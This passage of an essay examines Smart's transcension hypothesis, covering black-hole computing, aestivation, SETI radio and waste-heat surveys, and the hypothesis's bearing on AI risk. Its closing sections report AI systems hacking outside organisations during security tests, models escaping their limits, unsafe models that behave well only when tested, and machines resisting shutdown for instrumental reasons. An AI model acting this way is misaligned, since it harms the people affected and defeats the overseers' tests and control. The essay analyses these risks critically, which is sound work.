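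Dvali and Osmanov's result doesn't contradict Lloyd's table, because he holds the mass fixed and they hold the size fixed. A black hole's memory capacity grows with the square of its mass. One the size of a litre bottle could hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but it would weigh as much as seven Earths and, by their formula, take about 10⁵⁰ years to start releasing the information.

The delay arises because a black hole stores each bit with very little energy, and quantum theory requires a long time to read a signal that weak. Dvali and Osmanov conclude that civilisations would prefer many microscopic black holes to a few large ones, because they can read small holes sooner. However, dividing the same mass among a million holes also divides the total memory by a million.

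Small enough black holes have no storage advantage over ordinary matter. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ nuclei. A black hole lighter than roughly 260,000 tonnes would hold less information than the same mass of ordinary matter storing one bit on each nucleus. A black hole of exactly that mass would lose half its mass in about 140 days, emitting an average of 10¹⁸ watts, about 50,000 times the power the world uses.

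This counts against the idea that civilisations go silent. Black holes whose information can be read quickly also radiate strongly, and Dvali and Osmanov note that the radiation would include every kind of low-mass particle, including photons and neutrinos that detectors on Earth might pick up. Making the black holes would probably require violent particle collisions, which also produce radiation. Dvali and Osmanov agree with Smart about where civilisations are heading but expect them to be noticeable.

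### Energy, time travel and merger

Energy is the most convincing of the other attractions. Gas spiralling into a black hole can release about 6% of its mass as energy if the hole isn't rotating, and up to about 42% if the hole rotates as fast as possible. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7%. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that half of a black hole's own energy is free energy, which could in principle do work. But a civilisation can collect energy from falling gas only while it stays outside the black hole, so the energy from gas is a reason to live near a black hole rather than become one.

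Black holes also allow a kind of travel into the future, because gravity slows clocks. In the closest stable orbit around a non-rotating hole, a year on a spacecraft corresponds to 1.4 years far away. Going much further into the future would require a rapidly spinning hole or engines powerful enough to hover closer in. Computers near the hole would also run slower as seen from far away, so a civilisation that wanted to finish a calculation before its rivals would have to stay further out.

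Smart expects civilisations to merge eventually when their black holes do, and then to undergo some form of selection. But the black holes may not all merge. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), close encounters between stars will throw a large fraction of them out of their galaxies over about 10¹⁹ years, and only the rest will fall into the central black holes. Long before that, in roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried separate groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, so civilisations could at best merge with others in their own group. The last attraction, making new universes, depends on the unproven idea that black holes produce them.

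### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues have a different explanation for the missing civilisations. They suggest that advanced civilisations expand, secure their resources and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season.

The idea comes from Landauer's formula, in which the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Even a computer that uses mostly reversible operations has to erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in about 1.4 trillion years it will have fallen to its final temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so a joule could then be used to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. By that estimate, converting the Earth's mass to energy at that point would support more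 computing than converting the observable universe's mass would today.

Cold computing calls for nearly the opposite of Smart's design. A computer has to get rid of its heat, and a larger surface does that at a lower temperature. If the surroundings are cold enough to ignore, doubling a computer's radius while keeping its power the same lowers its temperature by a factor of 1.4, so each joule allows 1.4 times as many erasures. Using energy more slowly also helps. A civilisation has a reason to build small if it wants quick answers to problems it must solve step by step, but if it wants the most computing in total, it should build something large, cold and slow.

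Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a computer must dump its entropy into the radiation that fills space. But the universe is full of things that are out of balance with each other, such as hot and cold bodies, and these can absorb the entropy now.

Suppose a civilisation has two large blocks of matter, one hotter than the other. Until the blocks reach the same temperature, it can run an engine on the heat flowing between them and use the engine to clear errors from its computer, moving the errors' entropy into the colder block. If the process is perfectly reversible, the number of bits it can erase depends only on how far out of balance the blocks were at the start, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

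Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling of space gives it an extra reason to expand. It could trap some of today's radiation in containers and later exploit the temperature difference between it and the colder space outside, so even inert matter would be worth collecting to build the container walls. They acknowledge that their model is simple and may not hold in a realistic expanding universe.

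Their reply badly weakens the case for waiting but doesn't help Smart, because both sides expect that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible would gather matter from far away. Smart could answer that a civilisation might want only a limited amount of computing. Sandberg and colleagues agree that such civilisations might be common and might stay at home, but note that these civilisations would not prevent others from expanding.

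### One exception is enough

According to the subtitle of Smart's paper, advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe. If every civilisation disappears, the hypothesis can explain the silence regardless of how many there have been, how early they arose or what they wanted. Requiring every civilisation to leave also makes the hypothesis fragile, because a single one that kept expanding could be visible across enormous distances.

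Smart is inconsistent about whether transcension has exceptions. He writes that radio leakage should stop "without exception", but also that some civilisations resist transcension, which he calls developmental failures and "statistically very rare". He also allows for brief broadcasts and for some engineering in small parts of a few galaxies.

Even if civilisations very rarely resist transcension, there may still be exceptions. Suppose there have been a million civilisations and one in a thousand resists, which is similar to the weekly rate of loss that his research community gives for late pregnancy. Then a thousand civilisations would have resisted. For at least an even chance of no exceptions, the failure rate would have to be no higher than about one in 1.4 million.

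Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that humanity could probably launch probes to other galaxies in the foreseeable future, and that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now using similar methods. Smart therefore has to explain why no civilisation has reached us from those galaxies, as well as why the Milky Way is quiet.

A civilisation also contains many groups, and one of them might leave before the rest transcend. Those that transcend would leave their stars unused, so any group that did not would have more room to grow. Even a small minority that kept wanting to expand could eventually occupy most of the available space.

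We might not see a civilisation that resisted transcension, because it could die out, stagnate or decide to stay on one planet. Smart's hypothesis therefore requires only that no civilisation keeps expanding successfully, a weaker condition than every civilisation transcending. He also suggests that advanced civilisations might adopt an ethical rule against sending one-way messages and probes, because these would make the civilisations that received them more alike. But human societies have never had an ethical rule that everyone obeyed, and this one would have to hold among civilisations that had never met.

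Sandberg and colleagues face the same difficulty with dormant civilisations, and note that one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, would be enough to refute such an explanation. They suggest that an old and powerful civilisation might enforce good behaviour across a large region. Smart can't easily use this solution, because a civilisation inside a black hole could not police its neighbours, and one that stayed outside to do so would be an exception to his hypothesis.

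## What searches for extraterrestrial life can show about transcension

Nobody can test what a black hole would do for a civilisation, but astronomers can look for the traces that Smart expects civilisations to leave on the way there. He makes four predictions in *The transcension hypothesis*:

1. The radio, television and radar signals that leak from every young civilisation stop as it enters its technological singularity.
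2. Later, its planet and the planet's atmosphere also stop being visible.
3. An inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations have already left, has far fewer planets with signs of life than the regions further out.
4. A few civilisations may broadcast briefly before they go.

Astronomers have not confirmed any sign of life or technology beyond the Earth.

### How far away the Earth is detectable

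Astronomers can't observe leakage stopping until they can detect it. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away current and planned instruments could detect a copy of the Earth. For radio, they assumed one hour of observation with the Square Kilometre Array, which engineers are building in South Africa. For air pollution, they assumed 300 hours with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA is planning.

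| Signal from the Earth | Maximum distance in light years |
|---|---|
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Radio messages to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser messages to spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide from engines and power stations | 5.7 |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so by this estimate even the new array would narrowly fail to detect phone networks on its planets, though Sheikh and colleagues say the figure for phones is probably too low. The radar is much easier to detect, but it sends a narrow beam at targets in the solar system, and any particular star behind them would be in the beam only briefly.

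Brief leakage would also be hard to find even with perfect instruments. If each of the galaxy's 200 billion stars produces one civilisation at some point in 10 billion years, and each civilisation leaks signals for 200 years before it transcends, then on average 4,000 civilisations would be leaking at any moment, or one for every 50 million stars. A search of a million stars would probably find none, even with civilisations this common.

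By the same calculation, a search of 1,000 stars would have only one chance in 50,000 of including a leaking civilisation. Finding one in such a small search would count against Smart, because it would mean that leakage almost certainly lasts much longer than 200 years. Astronomers could draw this conclusion without knowing the civilisation's age, which is useful because the age of its star would give only an upper limit.

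### What radio surveys have found

Most searches look for signals that occupy a very narrow range of frequencies. One of the narrowest natural radio signals known is about 550 hertz wide, so a signal only a few hertz wide would almost certainly come from a transmitter.

The largest programme is Breakthrough Listen, which began in 2015 with $100 million committed over ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes its early surveys, one of which covered 1,327 nearby stars. The part of that survey done at Green Bank in West Virginia could detect a narrowband signal of about 7 trillion watts from a star 163 light years away. A transmitter broadcasting equally in all directions would need that much power, but a focused beam would need much less. By this measure, the radar at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico reached 20 trillion watts. The Green Bank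 survey could therefore have detected a similar radar at that distance if the beam had pointed at the Earth during the observation.

One signal in archived data from the Parkes telescope in Australia passed all of the programme's checks and seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The team then found similar signals in data taken while the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human.

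Breakthrough Listen now also searches data from telescopes while other astronomers use them. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.2 million pointings at the MeerKAT array in South Africa since 2022, including repeat visits. The system adds about 29,000 new stars a month and spends 290 seconds on each. At that rate it would need more than 140 years to cover 50 million stars.

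Searches for narrowband signals miss much of what a modern civilisation transmits, because phones and many radars spread their power over a wide band. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, measured the total radio brightness of stars within 326 light years. Active stars emit radio waves naturally, and distant galaxies sometimes line up with a star by chance, so he had to exclude both. His first comparison with a catalogue of radio sources gave 51 reliable matches. Fifty were known natural emitters, and the other source was not at the star.

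Croft then looked for fainter emission from 32,666 apparently single stars that are brighter than red dwarfs and not known to be strong natural emitters. He found one steady source and expected 1.3 by chance. He concludes that fewer than one in 6,700 of these stars has a steady transmitter stronger than about 2 × 10¹⁸ watts across the band he searched. That is about 100,000 times the power the world uses, so the result does not limit how common civilisations like ours could be. At its typical sensitivity, the survey could detect the Earth's total leakage from only a quarter of a light year away.

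Other surveys are extending the search. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) covers the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun. Any observers there could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun, which might give them a reason to signal. If the full survey finds nothing, it will rule out steady transmitters of Arecibo's strength, aimed at us from that region, out to between 32 and 79 light years. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) covers 50 to 86 megahertz, which includes some of the first television channels. Few published searches have covered frequencies this low, although Smart expects young civilisations to leak television signals.

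Even if astronomers saw a civilization's radio leakage stop, something other than transcension might be the cause. Croft notes that Earth's own leakage has shifted from a modest number of powerful broadcasters to huge numbers of weak transmitters. Because of this shift, a distant observer who had picked up early television from Earth might lose the signal.

Smart's prediction about brief broadcasts is very hard to test. Croft's images each cover about five seconds, and he typically has three per star. A beacon that came on for one day a year would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of them. Smart also says only that some civilisations may broadcast, so finding a few short signals or none would fit his prediction. A powerful beacon that ran for thousands of years would be evidence against it.

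### Waste heat from galaxies and stars

Heat is a better sign of a long-lived civilisation than radio, because a civilisation that captured most of a star's light would have to give off nearly all of that energy as heat. Machines at about room temperature would glow in infrared light, most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres.

In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues used data from NASA's WISE satellite to search about 100,000 galaxies for this glow. They found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. In 50 galaxies, the infrared light was strong enough that a civilisation could be turning more than half of the starlight into heat, but dust around young stars produces the same glow.

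The astronomer Michael Garrett checked the reddest candidates with radio data. Galaxies forming many stars emit radio waves roughly in proportion to their infrared light, and waste heat from machines would not follow this rule. Most of the candidates he could check followed it, so dust is the likely explanation.

Finding even one galaxy full of energy-collecting machines would be strong evidence against Smart's hypothesis. A civilisation would need tens of thousands of years to spread across a large galaxy, even at the speed of light, so it could not be a young one about to transcend. But the survey would have missed a civilisation that used 10% of its galaxy's starlight, or one that used a few thousand stars.

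Searches of single stars can detect smaller projects. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues examined about five million stars and picked out seven red dwarfs with more infrared light than they could easily explain. Partly enclosed stars would also show extra infrared light. Garrett and two colleagues soon found radio sources close to three of the seven. Their sharper images of one source, published in 2025, showed a giant black hole feeding in a distant galaxy behind the star. Warm dust in that galaxy probably supplies the extra infrared light. Garrett and his colleagues think similar galaxies could explain the extra light from the other six stars.

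### Signs of life on exoplanets

Testing Smart's predictions about planets requires astronomers to recognise planets with life, and nobody has confirmed a sign of life on any planet outside the solar system. The best-known claim concerns K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away with nearly nine times the Earth's mass. In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan of the University of Cambridge and colleagues reported that data from the Webb telescope showed dimethyl sulphide, a similar molecule, or both. On Earth, dimethyl sulphide comes mostly from marine plankton. The team estimated that chance would produce a signal this strong about 0.3% of the time.

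Other astronomers soon disputed the result. One reanalysis found that a flat line, with no molecules, fitted the data about as well, and another found the same for several other molecules. New observations published that July confirmed methane and carbon dioxide in the planet's atmosphere but gave no convincing evidence of dimethyl sulphide. Researchers have also found dimethyl sulphide in a comet, so its presence alone would not prove there was life.

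Astronomers know even less about smaller planets. TRAPPIST-1e is 40 light years away and about the size of the Earth. The first Webb results, published in September 2025, could not establish whether it has an atmosphere.

If a planet vanished, astronomers might still notice its gravity. The Earth pulls the Sun back and forth at about 9 centimetres per second. If engineers squeezed the Earth into a black hole, it would be less than 2 centimetres across and reflect no sunlight, but the pull would be the same. A star that wobbled as if it had an Earth-like planet, but had no visible planet, would be interesting evidence for Smart's hypothesis. Present instruments can't reliably measure a wobble this small, and they couldn't detect a planet whose mass had gone elsewhere.

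### Rival explanations for the silence

The simplest alternative to transcension is that life or intelligence is rare. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets that develop life. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that using a single guess for each factor is misleading because the factors are so uncertain. In their example, nine factors of 0.1 each multiply to one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If each factor could instead lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but there is a 21% chance that the galaxy has none.

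"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses more realistic ranges for the terms of the Drake equation and takes into account that no other civilization has been detected. It estimates the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%. The range is wide because so little is known about how life begins. The argument doesn't show that life is rare, but it removes much of the puzzle that transcension is supposed to solve.

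Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed nearly the opposite of transcension in 2021. If intelligence requires several improbable steps, as Carter argued, most civilisations should arise long after ours, because small stars will shine for trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones. In their model, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

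We would not see these civilisations because they travel almost as fast as the light they emit. If one started a billion light years away and expanded at 90% of the speed of light, its light would reach us after a billion years and its ships only 110 million years later (ignoring the expansion of space). Observers would therefore see no sign of such civilisations for most of their history. The argument depends on small stars having many habitable planets. If they don't, humanity did not appear especially early, and its timing needs no such explanation.

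Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI may end most civilisations. He argues that AI develops faster than the ability to live on several planets, so a disaster on one planet can destroy a civilisation. He estimates that technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years, which would leave only a handful in the galaxy at any time. One objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers might survive and spread, and would then be visible itself. Garrett answers that rival AI systems might destroy each other as well. This would have to happen nearly every time, so his explanation has the same weakness as Smart's, because a few exceptions could spread widely enough to be detected. The lack of detected civilisations also doesn't point to AI in particular, because nuclear war or engineered diseases would have the same effect if they ended civilisations as consistently.

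These explanations lead to different expectations about what astronomers will find:

| Explanation | Radio leakage | Large-scale waste heat | Planets with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | Almost none | None | Very few |
| Expanding civilisations are still far away | Almost none nearby | Visible only shortly before they arrive | Could be common |
| Civilisations end early | Brief | None | Usually still there afterwards |
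| Transcension | Brief | Little or none | Gone once a civilisation matures |

### Why silence leaves the odds unchanged

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations. It multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that each explanation gives to the evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(silence | transcension) / P(silence | rarity)

Suppose someone starts by giving transcension a probability of 10%, rare life 40%, and common civilisations that expand in plain sight 50%. Silence is 99% likely if civilisations transcend, 99% likely if life is rare, and 1% likely if visible civilisations are common. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.099, 0.396 and 0.005, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by that total gives the new probabilities:

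| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transcension | 10% | 19.8% |
| Life is rare | 40% | 79.2% |
| Common, visible civilisations | 50% | 1% |

The probability of transcension and the probability that life is rare have both doubled, so the odds between them are still one to four. The rise in the probability of transcension may be why the silence seems to support it. Further silent surveys would not change those odds. Finding that simple life is common would help, because it would count against the idea that life hardly ever starts, though intelligence might still be rare.

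### The missing planets

Smart's most useful prediction is that an inner ring of the galaxy should have few living planets. In 2004 Charles Lineweaver and colleagues estimated that the part of the galaxy best suited to complex life is a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the centre. They calculated that three-quarters of the stars in it are older than the Sun. Stars tend to be older towards the ring's inner edge, so civilisations there would have started earlier, and by Smart's account more of them should already have transcended.

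Radiation from exploding stars could produce the same pattern, and so could disturbed planetary orbits. Stars are more crowded towards the centre of the galaxy, so planets there are closer to more exploding stars, and nearby stars are more likely to disturb their orbits. Stars in the inner galaxy also contain more heavy elements, which makes giant planets more common, and a giant planet that moves inwards can throw an Earth-sized one out of its orbit. Stars also migrate over billions of years, which blurs any boundary.

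Astronomers also disagree about the pattern to expect without transcension. In a 2011 model, Michael Gowanlock and colleagues found that the inner galaxy should have the most habitable planets because it has so many stars, even though some of them explode. Smart compares the frequency of living planets rather than their number, but he would still need an accurate model of planets and radiation to know how many were missing.

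Civilisations might also leave the inner galaxy for other reasons. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury argue that advanced civilisations would tend to migrate outwards, partly because computers work more efficiently in colder places. They therefore recommend searching the outer disc. If astronomers found technology there and none further in, that would support the migration hypothesis rather than Smart's. If astronomers found no technology, just a shortage of living planets further in, migration would explain it only if departing civilisations removed or ruined their home planets.

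The prediction also requires civilisations to be common. If one living planet in a million produces a civilisation, transcension removes at most one living planet in a million, and no survey could detect the loss. Smart could then explain a missing gradient by saying that civilisations are rare, but their rarity would already explain most of our failure to detect them.

### What a usable test would need

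Comparing planets of different ages would be a better test than comparing only their distances from the galactic centre. Astronomers could choose stars with similar compositions in the same part of the galaxy and see whether signs of life are less common around the older ones. Exploding stars would affect old and young planets in the same region alike, at least in recent times. Sun-like stars brighten as they age and eventually make their planets too hot for life, so the best targets would be slightly smaller stars, which brighten more slowly. Finding that life is as common or more common on older planets would count against the claim that many living planets end in transcension. A decline with age would favour transcension over early extinction, because microbes and plants would usually outlive a civilisation that destroyed itself.

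The number of planets astronomers would need to observe depends on the size of the effect. If 30% of the younger planets showed signs of life and only 15% of the older ones did, astronomers would need about 120 planets in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each group. At 300 hours per planet, the smaller survey would take about eight years of continuous observing and the larger one more than 300 years.

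The Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant to examine about 25 potentially habitable planets, all fairly close to the Sun. Nearby stars range from newborn to more than 10 billion years old, so an age test could start with them, but their ages are often uncertain by a billion years or more. Testing the inner ring directly would mean observing planets about 3,000 light years away, towards the centre of the galaxy. A planet at that distance appears 3,600 times fainter than it would at 50 light years, so collecting as much light in the same time would take a mirror 60 times as wide, about 360 metres instead of 6.

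Even these sample sizes are based on half of the older living planets having gone. If only a tenth had gone, 27% of the older planets would show life instead of 30%, and astronomers would need about 3,500 planets in each group.

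## What the schemes imply for the risks of AI

Astronomers may need decades to find out whether old civilisations vanish, but governments and companies are making decisions about AI now. Some influential people in the industry appeal to a cosmic sequence when they discuss those decisions, arguing that machine intelligence is bound to come, that it will be safe, or that it would be good even if it replaced us. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because something can be inevitable without being safe or good.

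### From trend to inevitability

Christian leaves the future of his conscious planet open. Chaisson expects complexity to keep rising somewhere, but he also advises people to switch to solar power before waste heat becomes a problem, which assumes they can choose. Smart leaves less room for choice. He thinks machine intelligence will appear on every Earth-like planet, so people can influence its character but can't prevent it.

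Even if Smart is right, we can infer little about timing from this. In the discussion below *The Goodness of the Universe*, he told a reader that general AI was probably still many decades away, but less than five years later he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself. We can't get a date from the long record of rising complexity either, because life existed on Earth for more than 3.5 billion years before anyone built a computer, and the trend would look much the same if the first computer had come 100,000 years later.

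Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a winner of the Turing Award, has a better argument for inevitability because it doesn't depend on stars or cells. He gave it in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
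3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument. If each step independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 66%. Sutton would put the chance of each step much higher, and given unlimited time he may be right about the second and third.

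The other two steps are weaker. Countries can cooperate without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. That was an easier problem, because manufacturers found substitutes and the chemicals were worth far less than AI may be. The last step fits the history of humans and chimpanzees, but within human societies the cleverest people rarely command the army. Sutton himself points out that most people have no say over nuclear weapons. Power also depends on institutions, and people can still decide how much power to give machines.

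Believing that something is inevitable can also help bring it about. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this point in Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025), arguing that people who accept artificial general intelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he also finds it suspicious that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. They have a reason to repeat the forecast, though that doesn't make it false, and investors and politicians who believe it will act accordingly.

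David Vivancos, who runs a technology company in Madrid, takes the opposite view in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, a 2026 collection of essays by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues. He calls resistance to AI "an illusion of choice" and says that people who hesitate will lose their chance to shape it. Even a hermit in the wilderness, he argues, would benefit from weather forecasts made with AI. But governments can restrict a technology even when nobody can escape its effects, as they do when they ban particular industrial chemicals.

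Political choices already affect the pace. New York state has imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres, according to *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!. The newsletter opposes such measures and predicts that companies will still build the data centres if they are profitable enough, but more slowly and at greater cost. That delay would be a success for anyone who wants time to test AI systems.

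### Smart's case that the change will be safe

Smart thinks the arrival of machine intelligence will go well for people. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, he argues that a developing system becomes more stable as it matures, as a person does between childhood and old age. Networks outlast individuals and groups because they store what matters in many places. He also believes networks grow more ethical and empathic as they become more complex, and cites the psychologist Steven Pinker and others who describe a long decline in human violence.

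His 2026 essay applies these ideas to AI. He expects humans to remain as AI is added on top, because earlier networks didn't disappear when new ones formed. He thinks the pressures that give AI new abilities also make it more accountable, because an AI that invents facts or goes out of control is useless. He says people are domesticating AI as they once domesticated animals, and are "retiring" the systems that don't cooperate. AI systems increasingly check each other for bias, deception and security flaws. He expects large systems run by companies and governments to restrain personal AI that turns malicious, and millions of personal AI systems to resist when a large one overreaches.

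For that balance to work, personal AI has to become powerful. Smart cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that computing by small, locally run AI is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for large central systems. He also cites a projection that local AI will be the more capable by 2031. Five years of growth at the higher rate would multiply local computing by 3.2 million, which would take an enormous supply of chips and electricity even if efficiency kept improving. Many people who run AI on their own devices use copies of models that large companies trained, so a flaw in one popular model could appear at once in millions of the personal systems that are supposed to act as a check.

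Smart is less reassuring about new technology in general. He describes an "adaptation curve" on which the first generation of a technology is often dehumanising, the second often still is, and the third can be humane if people design it well. He places early cities, early factories and today's "unsecured and primitive" AI on this curve, so by his account AI is now at its most harmful stage. His optimism requires that societies survive early AI and have time to improve it, as they did with the first factories.

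### What happens to the members of a network

A network can survive while its members die. Smart wrote to the same reader that mass extinctions killed most species on Earth but reduced genetic diversity only a little, especially among the genes that guide development. New forms then evolved quickly. Even if he is right about the genes, trilobites shared many of them and still died out 252 million years ago.

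Neanderthals are a closer comparison. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but some of their genes survived in the genetic network, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have inherited roughly 2% of their DNA from them.

Smart makes a similar argument about the fall of Rome. He says it ended one set of organisations and priorities, while monks preserved practical skills, water wheels spread across Europe and science moved to the Middle East. The reader answered that life in England got worse for many people after the Romans left, and that travel and trade became harder. Both descriptions can be true, but someone living through such a fall would probably care more about the losses the reader describes.

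The reader also warned that a network can depend heavily on one member. Losing honey bees would damage many wild plants and crops, even though other pollinators exist. A society that ran all its power grids and payment systems on a few AI models would have the same weakness.

Older layers that survive may also lose their independence. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from free-living bacteria that probably had thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have only 37. They are very numerous but can't live outside a cell. Smart's claim that older networks persist would still hold if humans became similarly dependent.

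### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Smart's confidence rests on a record of past success, and only planets with successful histories have anyone to read the record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this problem in a 2010 paper and called it the "anthropic shadow". If a catastrophe has probability P, and observers still appear afterwards with probability Q, the share of observers who find such a catastrophe in their past is

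PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose that half of 1,000 planets suffer a catastrophe, and that only a tenth of those produce observers, while all the others do. There are then 500 planets with observers and no past catastrophe, and 50 with observers and a past catastrophe. Only about 9% of the planets with observers have had a catastrophe, although the true rate is 50%. If the catastrophe always prevents observers from appearing, no observers will find one in their own planet's past.

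The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the usual reasoning about the anthropic shadow is mistaken and that the shadow doesn't bias estimates of risk. Survival can be evidence of safety, because people are more likely to survive if the danger is low, but how much weight to give this evidence is still disputed. For asteroids, scientists can avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, where impacts didn't threaten human survival. Nobody has a comparable record of AI on other planets, and the suggestion that AI ends most civilisations is only one of many explanations for why none have been detected.

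Past survival is weak evidence about a new kind of danger. Humanity's survival of asteroids and ice ages doesn't show how it will fare with machines it has only just begun to build.

The record of declining violence is short as well. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined wars between states since 1823 and found that long periods of relative peace can occur by chance. He calculated that the peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be good statistical evidence of a change. Pinker also cites declines in murder and other kinds of cruelty, which are more convincing evidence. But a decline in murder doesn't limit the damage that one nuclear war or one dangerous machine could do.

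### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Smart expects AI to become more ethical as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A navigation app can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver plans to rob, and improving the app doesn't change the destination.

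He added that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. A machine designed to cure a disease and one designed to make paper clips could both do more if they had more computers and nobody switched them off. So a machine could come into conflict with people without hating them.

Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Others point out that Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible, and that developers build AI from human writing and then train it to be helpful. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't show that AI will be dangerous, and AI trained this way may well have decent goals. This is a reasonable source of hope, but it depends on people training AI well.

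Cooperation could give a machine a reason to treat people well, and Smart emphasises how much networks depend on it. A simple game shows when that works. Two partners each earn 3 points a round by cooperating. One of them can cheat for 5 points, but trust then collapses and the cheat earns only 1 point in each later round. If the chance of another round is w, cooperation pays at least as well when

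3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which means that w must be at least one half. Partners who expect to meet again do better by being honest. But suppose that the cheat can replace the other partner and earn 4 points in each later round. Cheating then pays however likely another round is. People and AI systems need each other at present, since the systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The incentive would weaken if machines learned to do all of that themselves.

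### Retiring the systems that fail

Selection can change behaviour quickly. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, breeders allowed only the tamest farm foxes to reproduce, and by the tenth generation nearly a fifth of the pups were eager for human contact. This result supports Smart's comparison with domestication. People also have more control over an AI model than a breeder has over a fox, because they can inspect, retrain or delete it.

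Events in 2026 also partly support his claim that people retire AI systems that don't serve them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training over the summer. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a model in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its limits during the tests. Withholding a finished product costs a company money, so these decisions are better evidence than a promise to be careful.

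But developers tightened their controls after serious incidents had already happened. Earlier in the year, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, and OpenAI described its case in a technical report in August.

Selection can often remove a fault only after it has become apparent. That is tolerable when failures are small and people can repair the damage. Engineers learned from early aircraft crashes, for example, and built safer aircraft. But a failure that disabled the people doing the selecting would end the process.

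Selection also depends on what the tests can detect. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are unsafe and tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones. Developers retire eight models, and two unsafe ones remain among the 92 that pass. If the unsafe models behave well whenever they are tested, the tests catch none of them and all 100 pass. The foxes in Siberia could not have passed this way, because they had no way of knowing which behaviour would get them bred.

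Buyers may tolerate an AI system that is very useful and occasionally dangerous, especially if the danger falls on someone else. Smart says that rogue AI is useless to the network, but companies, governments and customers decide which systems to keep, and their interests don't always match those of everyone the systems affect.

### From cosmic direction to value

Some people would welcome machine intelligence even if it replaced humanity. The best-known example is Google co-founder Larry Page, whose views on this have mainly been reported by others. The physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk in *Life 3.0* (2017). According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, they argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015, and Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful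 Apocalyptics'* adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted the best minds to win.

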